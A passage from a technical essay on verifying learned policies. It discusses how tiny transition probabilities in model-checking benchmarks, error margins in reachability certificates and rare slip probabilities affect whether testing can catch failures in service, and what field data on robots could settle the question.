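Some standard benchmarks contain very small transition probabilities. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* lists the smallest transition probability of each model it tests. It is 0.5 in one family of models, between 0.05 and 0.07 in another, 0.02 for a model of unreliable logic gates, 0.01 for a file transfer protocol, 0.0078 for Bluetooth and 0.001 for a grid world. It is below one in a million in two families of protocols.

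These two cases are less alarming than their small probabilities suggest, because so many outcomes have the same effect that missing a particular one makes no difference. In one, six machines elect a leader by each picking a number at random. If they choose among 11 numbers, each combination has a probability of 1/11⁶, or about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. In the other, up to 21 machines on a ring toss coins at the same moment. With 21 machines, each combination of tosses has a probability of 1/2²¹, or about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷.

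The largest leader election model took 153 seconds to check and the smallest 5 seconds. A rival method with a fixed stopping rule slowed down by about as much, so the extra time probably came from the number of possible outcomes rather than from waiting for a rare one.

A small p_min is therefore poor evidence that an environment is hard. This supports the view that the worst-case bounds are too pessimistic for typical models. Similarly, a benchmark with a tiny p_min does not necessarily test rare failures.

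### Certificates in slightly altered environments

Akshay and colleagues tested how often a certificate for reaching a target carries over from a learned model to the real system. Their theorem guarantees this if the margin 1 − Bη is positive, where B is the certificate's largest value and η the total error in the model's probabilities. For each of seven environments they computed a certificate for one version, altered the transition probabilities, and calculated whether the certificate was still valid. The last column gives the smallest expected fall per step, which must be positive for the certificate to be valid:

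| Environment | η | B | Margin | Smallest fall per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of 4 states, forward probabilities 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| The same cycle with a single 0.01 bottleneck | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| The same cycle, forward probabilities 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 5 states without loops back | 0.010 | 3.1 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Grid of 9 cells | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
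| Chain of 6 states | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| 100 states, one rare transition | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.7 | 0.96 |

The margin is negative in three of the seven environments, so the theorem guarantees nothing there, but the certificate is valid in all seven. Akshay and colleagues conclude that their condition is conservative. It multiplies the total error by the largest value anywhere, so one rare transition can make the margin negative even if the errors have little effect.

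The jammed door shows why one should expect this. Suppose a model says that each push opens the door with probability 0.01, so the certificate is 100 at the door and 0 at the dock. If the real probability is q, the certificate falls on average by

100q

per push. With q = 0.005, η is 0.01 and the margin is 0, so the condition fails. But the certificate still falls by 0.5 per push and is valid. It is valid for every positive q, however wrong the model is, and invalid only if the door is welded shut.

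The results show that certificates tolerate errors in the sizes of probabilities, whereas the impossibility theorem is about whether a transition exists. Akshay and colleagues took no samples in this experiment. They computed every number exactly from known probabilities, so no learner could have missed a transition. The forward probabilities they call rare are about 0.01, and 299 trials are enough to observe such a transition with 95 percent probability.

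### Which slip probabilities would cause trouble

Whether the worst case matters for a real robot depends on two numbers, the length of the test and the length of its service. Suppose testers try a brake a million times, and the robot then works for ten years, or about three billion steps. The table shows the chance that the brake passes the test and later slips in service:

| Slip probability q | Passes the test, then slips in service |
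|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | below 10⁻⁴³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.99 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.26 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.003 |

The dangerous values of q lie roughly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰. Below that range the brake probably won't slip during the robot's lifetime, so the defenders of typical environments are right that the smallest values don't matter in practice. But the range covers four orders of magnitude, and a larger fleet extends it to smaller values. With 1,000 robots in service, a brake with q = 10⁻¹² will slip on at least one of them with probability 0.95.

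The lever experiment lies outside this range. With q = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, the chance of never seeing the robot move is also below 10⁻⁴³. Benchmarks with moderate probabilities can show that learners do well when the test is much longer than 1/q, which nobody disputes. An experiment that tests the disputed case would have to fix the number of samples first, include values of q well below 1 divided by that number, and then run the learned policies long enough for the slips to occur.

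### Evidence that would settle the question

Even that experiment would only confirm the formula. We would still not know how often real systems have failures in the dangerous range, and finding out requires studying systems in use.

The most direct evidence would be failure records linked to test records. For each failure in service, an investigator would note whether the same kind of transition had occurred in testing, how many steps the system was tested for, and how many steps it ran in service before failing. If nearly all failures repeat transitions seen in testing, missed transitions are a minor problem for that kind of system, but if many are new, the worst case fairly describes ordinary practice. Reliability engineers have collected related data on software bugs, which suggest that many failures are new, but these data come from programs under repair rather than learned policies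 in physical surroundings.

Operators could also measure how often new transitions appear. A classical estimate due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing puts the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at roughly the share of past observations whose kind has occurred exactly once. If a fleet has logged ten million transitions and 40 of them are of a kind seen only once, about four in a million of the next transitions will be new. If the rate when testing ends still implies well over one new transition in a robot's working life, the robots will keep encountering transitions that the learner has never seen. Some will be harmless, so the operators would also have to record how many led out of the safe states.

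Finally, engineers could check how often designers are right about the transition graph. Designers would list the transitions they believe are impossible before testing, and engineers would later compare the list with the service records. Much of the argument that the hard environments are artificial depends on designers knowing which transitions are impossible. If the lists proved accurate over billions of steps, a learner could rely on them and would seldom need to rule out rare transitions from data. Shields and certificates built on the lists would fail, however, if the lists were often wrong.
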